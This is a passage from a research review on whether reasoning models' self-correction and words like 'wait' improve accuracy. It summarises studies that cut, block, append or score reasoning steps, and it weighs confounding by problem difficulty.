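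Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can draw out an ability a model already has. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten examples, too few to teach it much mathematics, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks.

| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Worked solutions with correct answers | 64.0% |
| Worked solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6% |
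| Worked solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.4% |
| Worked solutions with garbled text | 51.6% |
| Solutions to different problems | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

In a related test, the average score over four benchmarks peaked at 65.3 per cent with ten examples from each source, and training on up to 2,500 examples did no better. One would expect this if the training mainly taught the model which of its existing habits to use. Liu and colleagues found that this model is sensitive to the wording of its prompt, which fits the same explanation.

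Training on ten sound examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score over six benchmarks from 34.5 to 57.3 per cent, but DeepSeek-Math-7B's only from 9.9 to 10.2 per cent and a Mistral model's from 3.7 to 3.9 per cent. If the format itself supplied the ability, the weaker models should have improved too. DeepSeek-Math-7B had much room to improve, since its instruction-tuned version scored 37.8 per cent. But ten examples may have been too few for the weaker models to learn the format.

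The final-answer condition supports the scaffolding explanation. Training on ten bare answers can hardly have erased the model's knowledge of mathematics, but it led the model to answer without writing out steps, and accuracy collapsed. The model's ability depended on those steps. However, Yang and colleagues used ordinary worked solutions and did not study self-correction, so the result only concerns written working.

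Another control is to show the base model a few examples in its prompt without training it. Chandra and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B solved 12 per cent of MATH-500 with neither examples nor training, 17 per cent with examples in the prompt, and 19 per cent after training on wrong-answer traces. Prompting alone therefore produced five of the seven percentage points gained by training. On GSM8K, the model scored 25 per cent with examples in the prompt and 40 per cent after training on wrong-answer traces, so training there had an effect that a few examples did not reproduce.

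Even this larger gain might come from an ability the base model already had but didn't show when prompted. A stricter control would sample many answers per problem from the base model. If it sometimes solved the same problems, training on the altered traces would only have made those successes more frequent. The training would have had to add something new if the base model never solved them.

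## Studies of reasoning traces against accuracy and difficulty

Researchers can also study the traces that trained models write, without altering the training or the text. If models overproduce deliberation, it should be common where the risk of error is low, and it should rarely change an answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested these predictions by comparing traces with answer accuracy and problem difficulty. Hard problems cause both doubt and mistakes, so the results need careful interpretation.

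### What happens after the first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its trace and then keeps going. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that stated a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted about 94 per cent of a sample of these answers. They call the text between consecutive answers a reflection.

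A reflection is confirmatory if the model keeps the same answer and corrective if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. More than 90 per cent of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent were corrective. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2 per cent figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. Repeated confirmation also lowers the figure. If a model corrects a wrong answer and then confirms the new one four times, only one of its five reflections is corrective. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2 per cent on first answers to 84.7 per cent on final answers, so reflection removed nearly a fifth of its errors.

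Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the text that follows an answer. They trained a small model to detect an answer as soon as it appeared and stopped Qwen3-8B there. Qwen3-8B used 29.9 per cent fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points. On MATH-500, its error rate rose from 2.6 to 5.6 per cent. A second small model then predicted from the question alone whether reflection would help. If it predicted a benefit, Qwen3-8B could continue to a third answer. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and saved 24.5 per cent of tokens.

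The study counts only what follows the first complete answer. If a model writes "wait" and fixes a slip halfway through a long calculation, that correction is treated as part of reaching the first answer. The results therefore show that models reconfirm their answers far more often than they change them, but not that models rarely correct themselves.

### Reflection on easy and hard problems

The eight models stated more answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, than on the AIME competition problems. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty, but their detailed figures, averaged here over the eight models, are more mixed.

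| | MATH-500 (easier) | AIME 2024 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stated per trace | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Tokens before the first answer | 2,289 | 9,701 |
| Tokens after the first answer | 2,063 | 2,782 |
| Accuracy of the first answer | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the final answer | 94.7% | 73.8% |

The models reflected more often on the easier problems but wrote somewhat less text in doing so, probably because an easy answer takes less work to check. Two of the eight models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b, also stated fewer answers on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. But reflection did take up a smaller share of the average trace on harder problems, falling from almost half on MATH-500 to less than a quarter on AIME 2024.

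Reflection also removed a larger share of first-answer errors on the easier set, about 42 per cent on MATH-500 compared with only about 2 per cent on AIME 2024. A model may be able to spot a slip in a short solution but be unable to repair a long one that rests on a wrong idea. If so, checking would bring the greatest gain per token on problems that are fairly easy but not trivial. Some of the apparent corrections on MATH-500 may be mistakes by the answer finder, since only 9 per cent of first answers there were wrong and human checkers rejected about 6 per cent of the answers it found.

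The evidence that models overproduce reasoning is therefore strongest when they repeatedly confirm an answer. Checking an easy answer once may be useful, but a fourth check seems to add little. Mistral's Magistral-Small stated an average of 9.3 answers per trace on MATH-500, although 94 per cent of its first answers were correct.

### Training on traces with more reflection

If most reflections change nothing, training on them might teach a model nothing useful. Kang and colleagues tested this with traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cut after the first through sixth answers, and had the model that wrote the trace add a conclusion to each version. The six resulting datasets each had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only 3,405 problems, while the one with the least covered 6,754.

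The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these datasets. When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six-answer traces were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on one-answer traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models trained on six-answer traces wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection. When the traces came from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, including 2.65 from better first answers.

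The student models learned to solve problems better from their teacher's reflections, but they also copied the habit of reflecting, which did little for them. Kang and colleagues suggest that the reflections are useful for teaching because they show the student several ways to solve the same problem, though they did not test this explanation.

The student model did not learn to correct itself from examples of successful correction either. The researchers took about 6,000 problems, each with one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of problems for which the student was trained on the correcting trace, from none to all. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no consistent trend. Whatever the share, the student followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time.

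Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. It improved first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 in a 7-billion-parameter model, and by 4.6 and 0.3 points in a 32-billion-parameter model. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made "wait" a better signal of arithmetic errors in Olmo 3. Both findings can be true, since catching more errors before the first answer would improve that answer.

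### Why doubt can go with failure and still help

Other studies compare the accuracy of traces that contain some sign of deliberation with the accuracy of those that don't. This comparison can give the wrong answer even with millions of traces. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and "wait" is more common on the hard ones. In this invented example, the word goes with higher accuracy on both kinds of question:

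| | Correct with "wait" | Correct without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All questions | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

In the bottom row, accuracy is 33 points lower for traces that contain "wait", but this doesn't show that the word lowers accuracy. "Wait" appears mostly on hard questions, where the model usually fails anyway. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both whether the word appears and whether the answer is correct.

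Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem but leaves another, which is that a useful "wait" should appear in the attempts that went wrong early. Suppose that half of 100 attempts at one question contain an early mistake. The model writes "wait" in 40 of those 50 attempts and corrects 20 of them. It also writes "wait" in 10 of the 50 attempts without an early mistake, and these still reach the right answer. Accuracy is then 60 per cent with "wait" and 80 per cent without it, although the word led to 20 extra correct answers and no extra wrong ones.

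The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A model that is good at a type of problem may be more likely both to correct its mistakes and to reach the right answer. Corrections would then correlate with correct answers even if the answers never depended on them.

### Which behaviours go with correct answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether reasoning training makes a model do more of the things that go with correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models on six sets of questions, some of which included images. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace showed any of nine behaviours, such as planning or self-correction. They define the Behavioral Lift of a behaviour b as a difference between two accuracies:

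Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

A lift of +10 points means that traces with the behaviour were correct 10 percentage points more often. Nyandwi and colleagues treat lift as a descriptive measure, not a causal one.

Reasoning models differed most from comparison models, mainly ordinary instruction-tuned ones, in correcting themselves, testing hypotheses and expressing uncertainty. None of these behaviours had a high lift. To control for question difficulty, the researchers also sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a reasoning version and an instruct version of Qwen3-4B, then compared traces with and without each behaviour on the same problem. The table gives results for text-only models, with differences in percentage points.

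| Behaviour | Share of MATH-500 traces, reasoning vs comparison models | Behavioral Lift | Same question, reasoning model | Same question, instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% vs 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% vs 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% vs 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Calibrated confidence | 66.1% vs 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
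| Using the right knowledge | 78.9% vs 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 | +72.8 |

The self-correction results count against the claim that the careful style has no function. On the same question, the reasoning model's accuracy was 27 percentage points higher in traces where it corrected itself than in traces where it didn't. The difference for the instruct model was 8 points. A trace counted as self-correction only if it revised an earlier claim, so using the word "wait" was not enough.

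Expressing uncertainty looks much more like a habit with no function. Responses that expressed it were less accurate overall, but among the reasoning model's responses to the same question, accuracy was almost the same with or without it. Question difficulty may therefore explain most of the overall gap.

The lift of nearly 80 points for calibrated confidence is less trustworthy. The judge was supposed to mark a trace as calibrated if its expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning, so a hesitant trace with weak reasoning should qualify even if its answer is wrong. But Nyandwi and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer along with the trace, and it marked 84.7 per cent of correct text-only traces as calibrated and only 0.6 per cent of wrong ones. The judge may have partly been labelling correctness, which would inflate the lift.

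The researchers reply that the judge rarely found calibration in lucky guesses, where a trace reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and did so in only 3.4 per cent of the text-only cases. This shows that the label reflects more than the final answer, but the same judge also classified the traces as lucky guesses. Hiding the correct answer from the judge would be a cleaner test. Seeing that answer could also make the judge more likely to identify a self-correction that leads to it, although a revision is usually clear from the text.

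Self-correction mattered most when the reasoning had failed. Among 4,778 traces in which the judge found at least one reasoning failure, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered from such failures in 40.8 per cent of cases and comparison models in 17.8 per cent. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, however, the comparison models recovered more often and were more accurate overall, with an accuracy of 58.4 per cent against 54.1 per cent.

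Nyandwi and colleagues compared reasoning and instruct versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on visual mathematics problems. The accuracy lift associated with self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model still corrected itself in 61.3 per cent of its traces, compared with 11.3 per cent for the instruct version, but was only 1.7 points more accurate. This fits the idea that models can keep correcting themselves when they no longer need to, although the lift does not control for question difficulty.

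### Changes of strategy partway through a trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something closer to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and saved versions along the way. The models attempted mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. The study covers more than a million traces.

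A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its approach. About 6.3 per cent of traces contained shifts. This strict definition excludes most ordinary double-checking, so the figure is a poor measure of how often models write "wait".

Traces with a shift in strategy were usually less accurate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model, accuracy was 2.57 per cent with a shift and 16.44 per cent without one. However, these figures pool three very different tasks, and about 83 per cent of the traces with shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of Rush Hour more than any effect of changing strategy.

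On mathematics alone, traces with shifts were 18.35 points less accurate than those without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for which problem the model was attempting, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, it shrank from 37.9 to 8.3 points. Much of this gap therefore arose because shifts were more common on problems the models tended to fail. On crosswords, traces with shifts were 10.5 points more accurate before this adjustment, but the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

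The remaining gap of 8.3 points does not establish that changing strategy hurts, because attempts that had already gone wrong would be more likely to contain a shift, as in the example of 100 attempts at one question. The mathematics prompt also limited the whole output to 750 tokens, while the models studied by Kang and colleagues wrote about 2,300 tokens on the same problem set before giving a first answer. Under that limit, a model that abandons one method may have little room to finish another.

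These differences may also explain why Nyandwi and colleagues found a positive result on the same problems. Their Qwen3-4B model had special training in long reasoning and could write far more. They also counted any revision of an earlier claim, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for larger changes of approach. Giving up on a method is probably a stronger sign that an attempt is going wrong than fixing a slip is.

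d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also defined a formal "aha moment". Earlier versions of the model had to fail the problem almost every time and rarely shift on it, and the current version had to do better in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Such events were very rare. In mathematics, with the most random sampling they used, they found 92 in 16,000 combinations of problem and training stage. Their models gained only a few points of accuracy from training, though, so there was not much sudden improvement to find.

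They applied the same method to DeepSeek-R1 and found shifts in about 5 per cent of its MATH-500 traces. Accuracy was 20.4 per cent with a shift and 54.3 per cent without one. Both scores are far below the 98.4 per cent that a later version of R1 achieved on the same problems in tests by Kang and colleagues, so something in the setup, perhaps the token limit, probably held the model back. This makes the result weak evidence about how R1 normally reasons.

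### Adding a cue to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made models reconsider. After a model had answered, they queried it again under the same settings and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, a gain of 8.41 points. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

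The experiment does not isolate the effect of the cue, because d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report no second attempt without it. Luck alone can't explain the gain, since a fresh attempt under the same settings would on average be as accurate as the first. But a second attempt that builds on the first could be more accurate even without the cue. The added text also included an instruction to think step by step, which may have helped more than "wait" did. A fair control would give the model a second attempt with a neutral sentence of the same length.

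The gain was larger where the model had been less certain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. In a larger set of mathematics traces, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points in the rest. This fits the idea that reconsidering helps most when the risk of error is high. It may also partly reflect chance, because an unusually bad attempt tends to be followed by a better one.

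The same cue raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a smaller sample by 5.97 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.19. An external prompt to reconsider can change answers, but whether it improves them depends on the model.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

Extra reasoning can make answers worse as well as waste tokens. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, describe "answer drift", in which a model states the correct answer partway through its trace, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. For example, a model might correctly say that 91 is not prime, doubt its multiplication and finally answer "prime". This is the clearest form of harmful overthinking, because the model would have been right if it had stopped earlier.

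Kang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the harm and benefit of continuing past the first answer. Final answers were more accurate than first answers in 35 of their 40 combinations of model and problem set, equally accurate in two, and less accurate in three. Continuing therefore usually corrected more answers than it spoiled.

Lee and colleagues also looked for verbal signs of overthinking in 960 traces by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME problems. They counted repeated calculations, where a trace worked out the same number three or more times, and phrases of self-contradiction, such as "which is impossible". Because longer traces were less accurate, the researchers sorted them all into five groups by length. Within each group, both signs were more frequent per 100 words in wrong traces than in correct ones, and the difference was clearer for repeated calculations.

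Length alone therefore does not explain why these signs accompany failure, but difficulty still might. Two traces of similar length can come from problems of very different difficulty, and the harder problem may produce both more repetition and more errors. A contradiction can also be useful, because a model that writes "which is impossible" may have just detected an error in an earlier step.

The researchers then tried to discourage only the harmful deliberation. Ordinary outcome reward also penalises the steps that reached a correct answer if the model later abandons that answer. Their method, DASH, divides a trace at each stated answer. It rewards the segments that lead to a correct answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. It gives smaller rewards for repeated confirmation.

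Adding DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95 to 57.48 per cent with GRPO, and from 58.13 to 59.45 per cent with a variant of GRPO. A simple bonus for short correct answers gave 56.88 per cent. In correct traces, the model trained with DASH ran into a contradiction and then resolved it 0.92 times on average, compared with 0.47 for GRPO alone. The gains in accuracy are small, and DASH lowered the accuracy of the GRPO variant on one benchmark. But average accuracy and productive self-correction both increased, which suggests that such correction is not purely stylistic.

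### Designs that deal with confounding

Nyandwi and colleagues compared traces for the same question, which removes the effect of the question's difficulty but can't show whether an attempt was already going well or badly when the model wrote the marker. Lee and colleagues matched traces on length, which controls for even less.

Comparing a model's first and final answers in the same trace is better because it keeps the question and the attempt the same. The first answer shows what the model would have said had it stopped there. Kang and colleagues' design can therefore measure the benefit of continuing to reason, but not whether words like "wait" contribute to it. A model might gain as much by silently working through the problem again.

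In an experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues told a Qwen3-4B reasoning model to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.2 per cent on MATH-500 and from 58.4 to 46.3 per cent on another set of mathematics questions. It also fell on difficult science questions, but that fall was not statistically significant. Since the same model answered the same questions with and without the instruction, differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. But the instruction also changed much else about the traces, and constant doubt that a model is told to express may work differently from doubt it expresses without being told.

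The planted-error test by Kou and colleagues also holds the state of the attempt fixed, but it shows only whether a marker such as "wait" appears in response to mistakes. To show whether the marker then helps, an experimenter has to stop a trace where "wait" would appear, continue it many times with and without the word, and compare the answers. Experimenters can test individual reasoning steps in the same way, by deleting or altering them.

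## Experiments that delete, alter or resample reasoning steps

If the careful style has no function, deleting or altering it should leave a model's answers unchanged. Researchers have tested this on whole traces, single steps and words like "wait". The results depend heavily on which of these they change and on whether the model is allowed to continue reasoning afterwards.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

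Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed tests that researchers still use in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, applies them to languages with different amounts of training data. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question, averaging four sentences each.

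In one test, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately, a technique called forced answering. In another, they had a second model write a mistake into one sentence and let the chat model continue from there. The table shows how often these changes led to a different answer, averaged over all points where they intervened.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
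|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers depended heavily on its trace for algebra and very little for easy science questions. But a trace that influences the answer doesn't necessarily improve it. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag accuracy fell.

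A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did on seven of the eight sets. On addition problems, models relied on the trace less when the sums were easier. Both results suggest that a trace matters most when the model can't solve the problem without it.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every question set, so the exact phrasing was probably not carrying hidden information. This doesn't test whether the careful style matters, because a reworded trace can sound just as careful as the original. In a footnote, they mention that a cautious style might improve answers by prompting the model to imitate a more thoughtful writer. They did not test this, but they cite earlier evidence against it. Their four-sentence traces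 also left little room for second thoughts, which became common only with later reasoning models.

### Blocking "wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped reasoning models from writing deliberation markers. Their method, NoWait, lowers the scores of certain tokens so far that the model almost never chooses them. These include "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "check", "verify" and "now". The table shows accuracy before and after blocking on three sets of competition problems, from easiest to hardest.

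| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the changes there amount to about one problem or less. Some of the gains on AMC may come from the length limit, since a response that reached 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong.

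Discouraging the reasoning itself lowered accuracy far more than blocking words did. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt designed to make the models skip their reasoning, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 40.0 per cent for QwQ-32B and 20.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The models needed to work through the problems, but they could mostly do so without the blocked words.

The models could also still check their work with the markers blocked. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the block, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. NoWait therefore removes the words that announce a check more reliably than it removes the check itself, so its results can't show that checking is useless.

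Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, got a similar result with a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When they penalised eight markers, the model wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per response, and its accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed at any of the five difficulty levels.

Ding and colleagues also found a reason these words recur so often. When they inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none, the model became about 100 times more likely to write the word again over the next 20 positions. This supports the overproduction claim, because a word that makes itself more likely can keep recurring in a trace even when the risk of error hasn't changed.

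Blocking markers sometimes lowers accuracy. The accuracy of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, fell from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent on EMMA-mini, a difficult visual test, while its traces shrank by 60 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested three smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by distillation. These lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025, whereas Qwen3-32B, which Wang and colleagues classify as trained by reinforcement learning, stayed roughly level.

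This finding fits poorly with the full hypothesis, under which the markers should have the least function in models that learned by imitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the structure of the traces they copied, and that removing the markers breaks that structure. But the distilled models were also smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so size could explain some of the difference. Ding and colleagues' distilled model lost almost no performance, but it was tested on easier problems, on which Wang and colleagues' distilled models also lost little.

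### Appending "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did the opposite and added the word. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Gemini model. Whenever the new model, s1-32B, tried to end its trace, they could block the ending and append "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it reread the question and counted three.

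With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50 to 57 per cent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the ending too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words. They stopped the model from ending its trace twice and appended either a word or nothing.

| What the researchers did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
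|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Made it continue, adding nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, which could easily be luck. When the model had to keep writing, it solved 14 more problems on MATH-500 and 9 more on GPQA Diamond with "Wait" than with no cue. This is stronger evidence that some cue to reconsider is useful when a model has to continue. On MATH-500, however, "Wait" only prevented a loss, since the model did just as well when it could stop.

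*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" does not help consistently. s1's performance rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. The paper attributes most or all of the apparent link between longer traces and higher accuracy to the loss of accuracy when traces are cut short. This is good evidence that the model needs its ordinary trace, but not that extending the trace helps much.

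### Two roles for "wait"

Blocking "wait" can do little harm while adding it sometimes helps, because the word does different things at different points in a trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces short at many points and measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability tended to jump rather than rise steadily. A "wait" before the jump, which they call a "rethink", typically questions or extends the reasoning, while one after it, a "recall", rechecks an answer that is already likely.

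If many of the markers that NoWait blocks are recalls, removing them would save tokens without changing many answers. Appending "Wait" is more likely to help when the model is about to stop with a wrong answer, because it gives the model another attempt. The results for s1-32B fit this account. The model got half of its AIME answers wrong, which left many to correct, but it was already right on 93 per cent of MATH-500. Hwang and colleagues likewise suggest that appending "Wait" works by adding rethinks until the probability jumps.

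They also compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, and the other, s1.1-32B, on about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. On problems it solved, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as the other model. But a rethink by the model trained on more examples was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

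The model trained on fewer traces had therefore learned to write "wait" often, but used it less productively than the better model. The better model had also learned by imitation, so with enough examples, imitation can evidently teach a model where "wait" is useful.

When Hwang and colleagues blocked "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if" in the model with more training, its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent. For s1.1-32B, blocking a similar list raised accuracy from 70.2 to 71.2 per cent. The lists include ordinary words such as "in" and "if", so the loss may have little to do with deliberation.

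Hwang and colleagues stress that their analysis of the two roles is correlational, so a "wait" shortly before the jump may not have caused it. The classification also depends on a jump towards the correct answer, so it provides little information about traces without one.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score measures how much an individual step affects the answer. They compare a step s with an altered version s′, usually made by raising or lowering each number by 1, 2 or 3. If a step has no numbers, they delete it. They then make the model answer immediately and record the probability of a, the model's answer after its full trace.

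They do this twice, once with the earlier steps C intact and once with an altered version of them, C′. Zhao and colleagues define the score as:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| )

The first difference measures necessity, or whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are sound. The second measures sufficiency, or whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable.

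Suppose a model calculates 12 × 15 + 20 by writing that 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 + 20 = 200, and then checks the result by working backwards. To score the check, an experimenter alters the numbers in the check, in the earlier steps, or in both. The probabilities of the answer 200 in this table are invented.

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
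| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is the average of 0.02 and 0.60, or 0.31. A test of necessity alone would have found almost no effect, because the answer was already written. The second row shows that the model can use the check to recover from faulty working. If the differences were 0.002 and 0.004, the score would be 0.003. Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative.

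Because the score uses absolute values, a step that lowers the probability of the answer by 0.60 counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. It measures a step's influence rather than its usefulness, so a high-scoring step may be a mistake that the model followed.

### How many steps are decorative

By this measure, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH problems were decorative. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influence was also very uneven from step to step. On AIME problems, only 6.4 per cent of the steps by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above 0.3.

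Some decorative steps were checks. For example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression and then verified the result, but altering the verification changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion. Most decorative steps, however, were intermediate calculations, so much of the reasoning without measured influence looks like ordinary algebra.

The score may also miss the effect of second thoughts, because the model has to answer immediately after the step, and so the score can't measure any effect that depends on further reasoning. For example, "Wait, maybe I should factor this instead" may leave the immediate answer unchanged but still lead the model towards a solution ten steps later.

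Zhao and colleagues also ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces by score, removed some and had the model answer from the rest. Removing the lower-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Part of this contrast may be trivial, since a step that states the answer would probably score highly and so remain when the lower-scoring half is removed.

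Training on pruned traces is a stronger test because the model has to write its own reasoning afterwards. The researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 per cent, while its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper's text reports this as a 66 per cent cut, but 66 per cent is the share that remained. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent with 20 per cent fewer tokens, so the model evidently did not need much of what it used to write.

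### Importance as advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by letting the model continue reasoning. They stop a trace before the step, have the model finish it 50 times and count how often it reaches the original answer. They do the same from just after the step. The step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, is the difference:

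A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after the model adds a. Unlike the True-Thinking Score, advantage includes effects that appear only many steps later.

Two similarly worded sentences from one geometry trace had different effects on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again, which did not change the chance. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That led it to a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

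Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points. They studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly in a mode without long reasoning traces. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of all steps in the smallest model and an even smaller share when it wrote long traces.

A language model sorted the steps by type. In correct answers, most steps that manage uncertainty changed little, but they were more likely to be consequential than most other types, both with and without long traces. Self-checks ranked alongside them in the mode without long traces, where both types were uncommon, and active computation was the other leading type in the mode with long traces. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that expressions of doubt are merely for show.

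In wrong answers, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. When the model did not write long traces, it seems to have often produced a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it.

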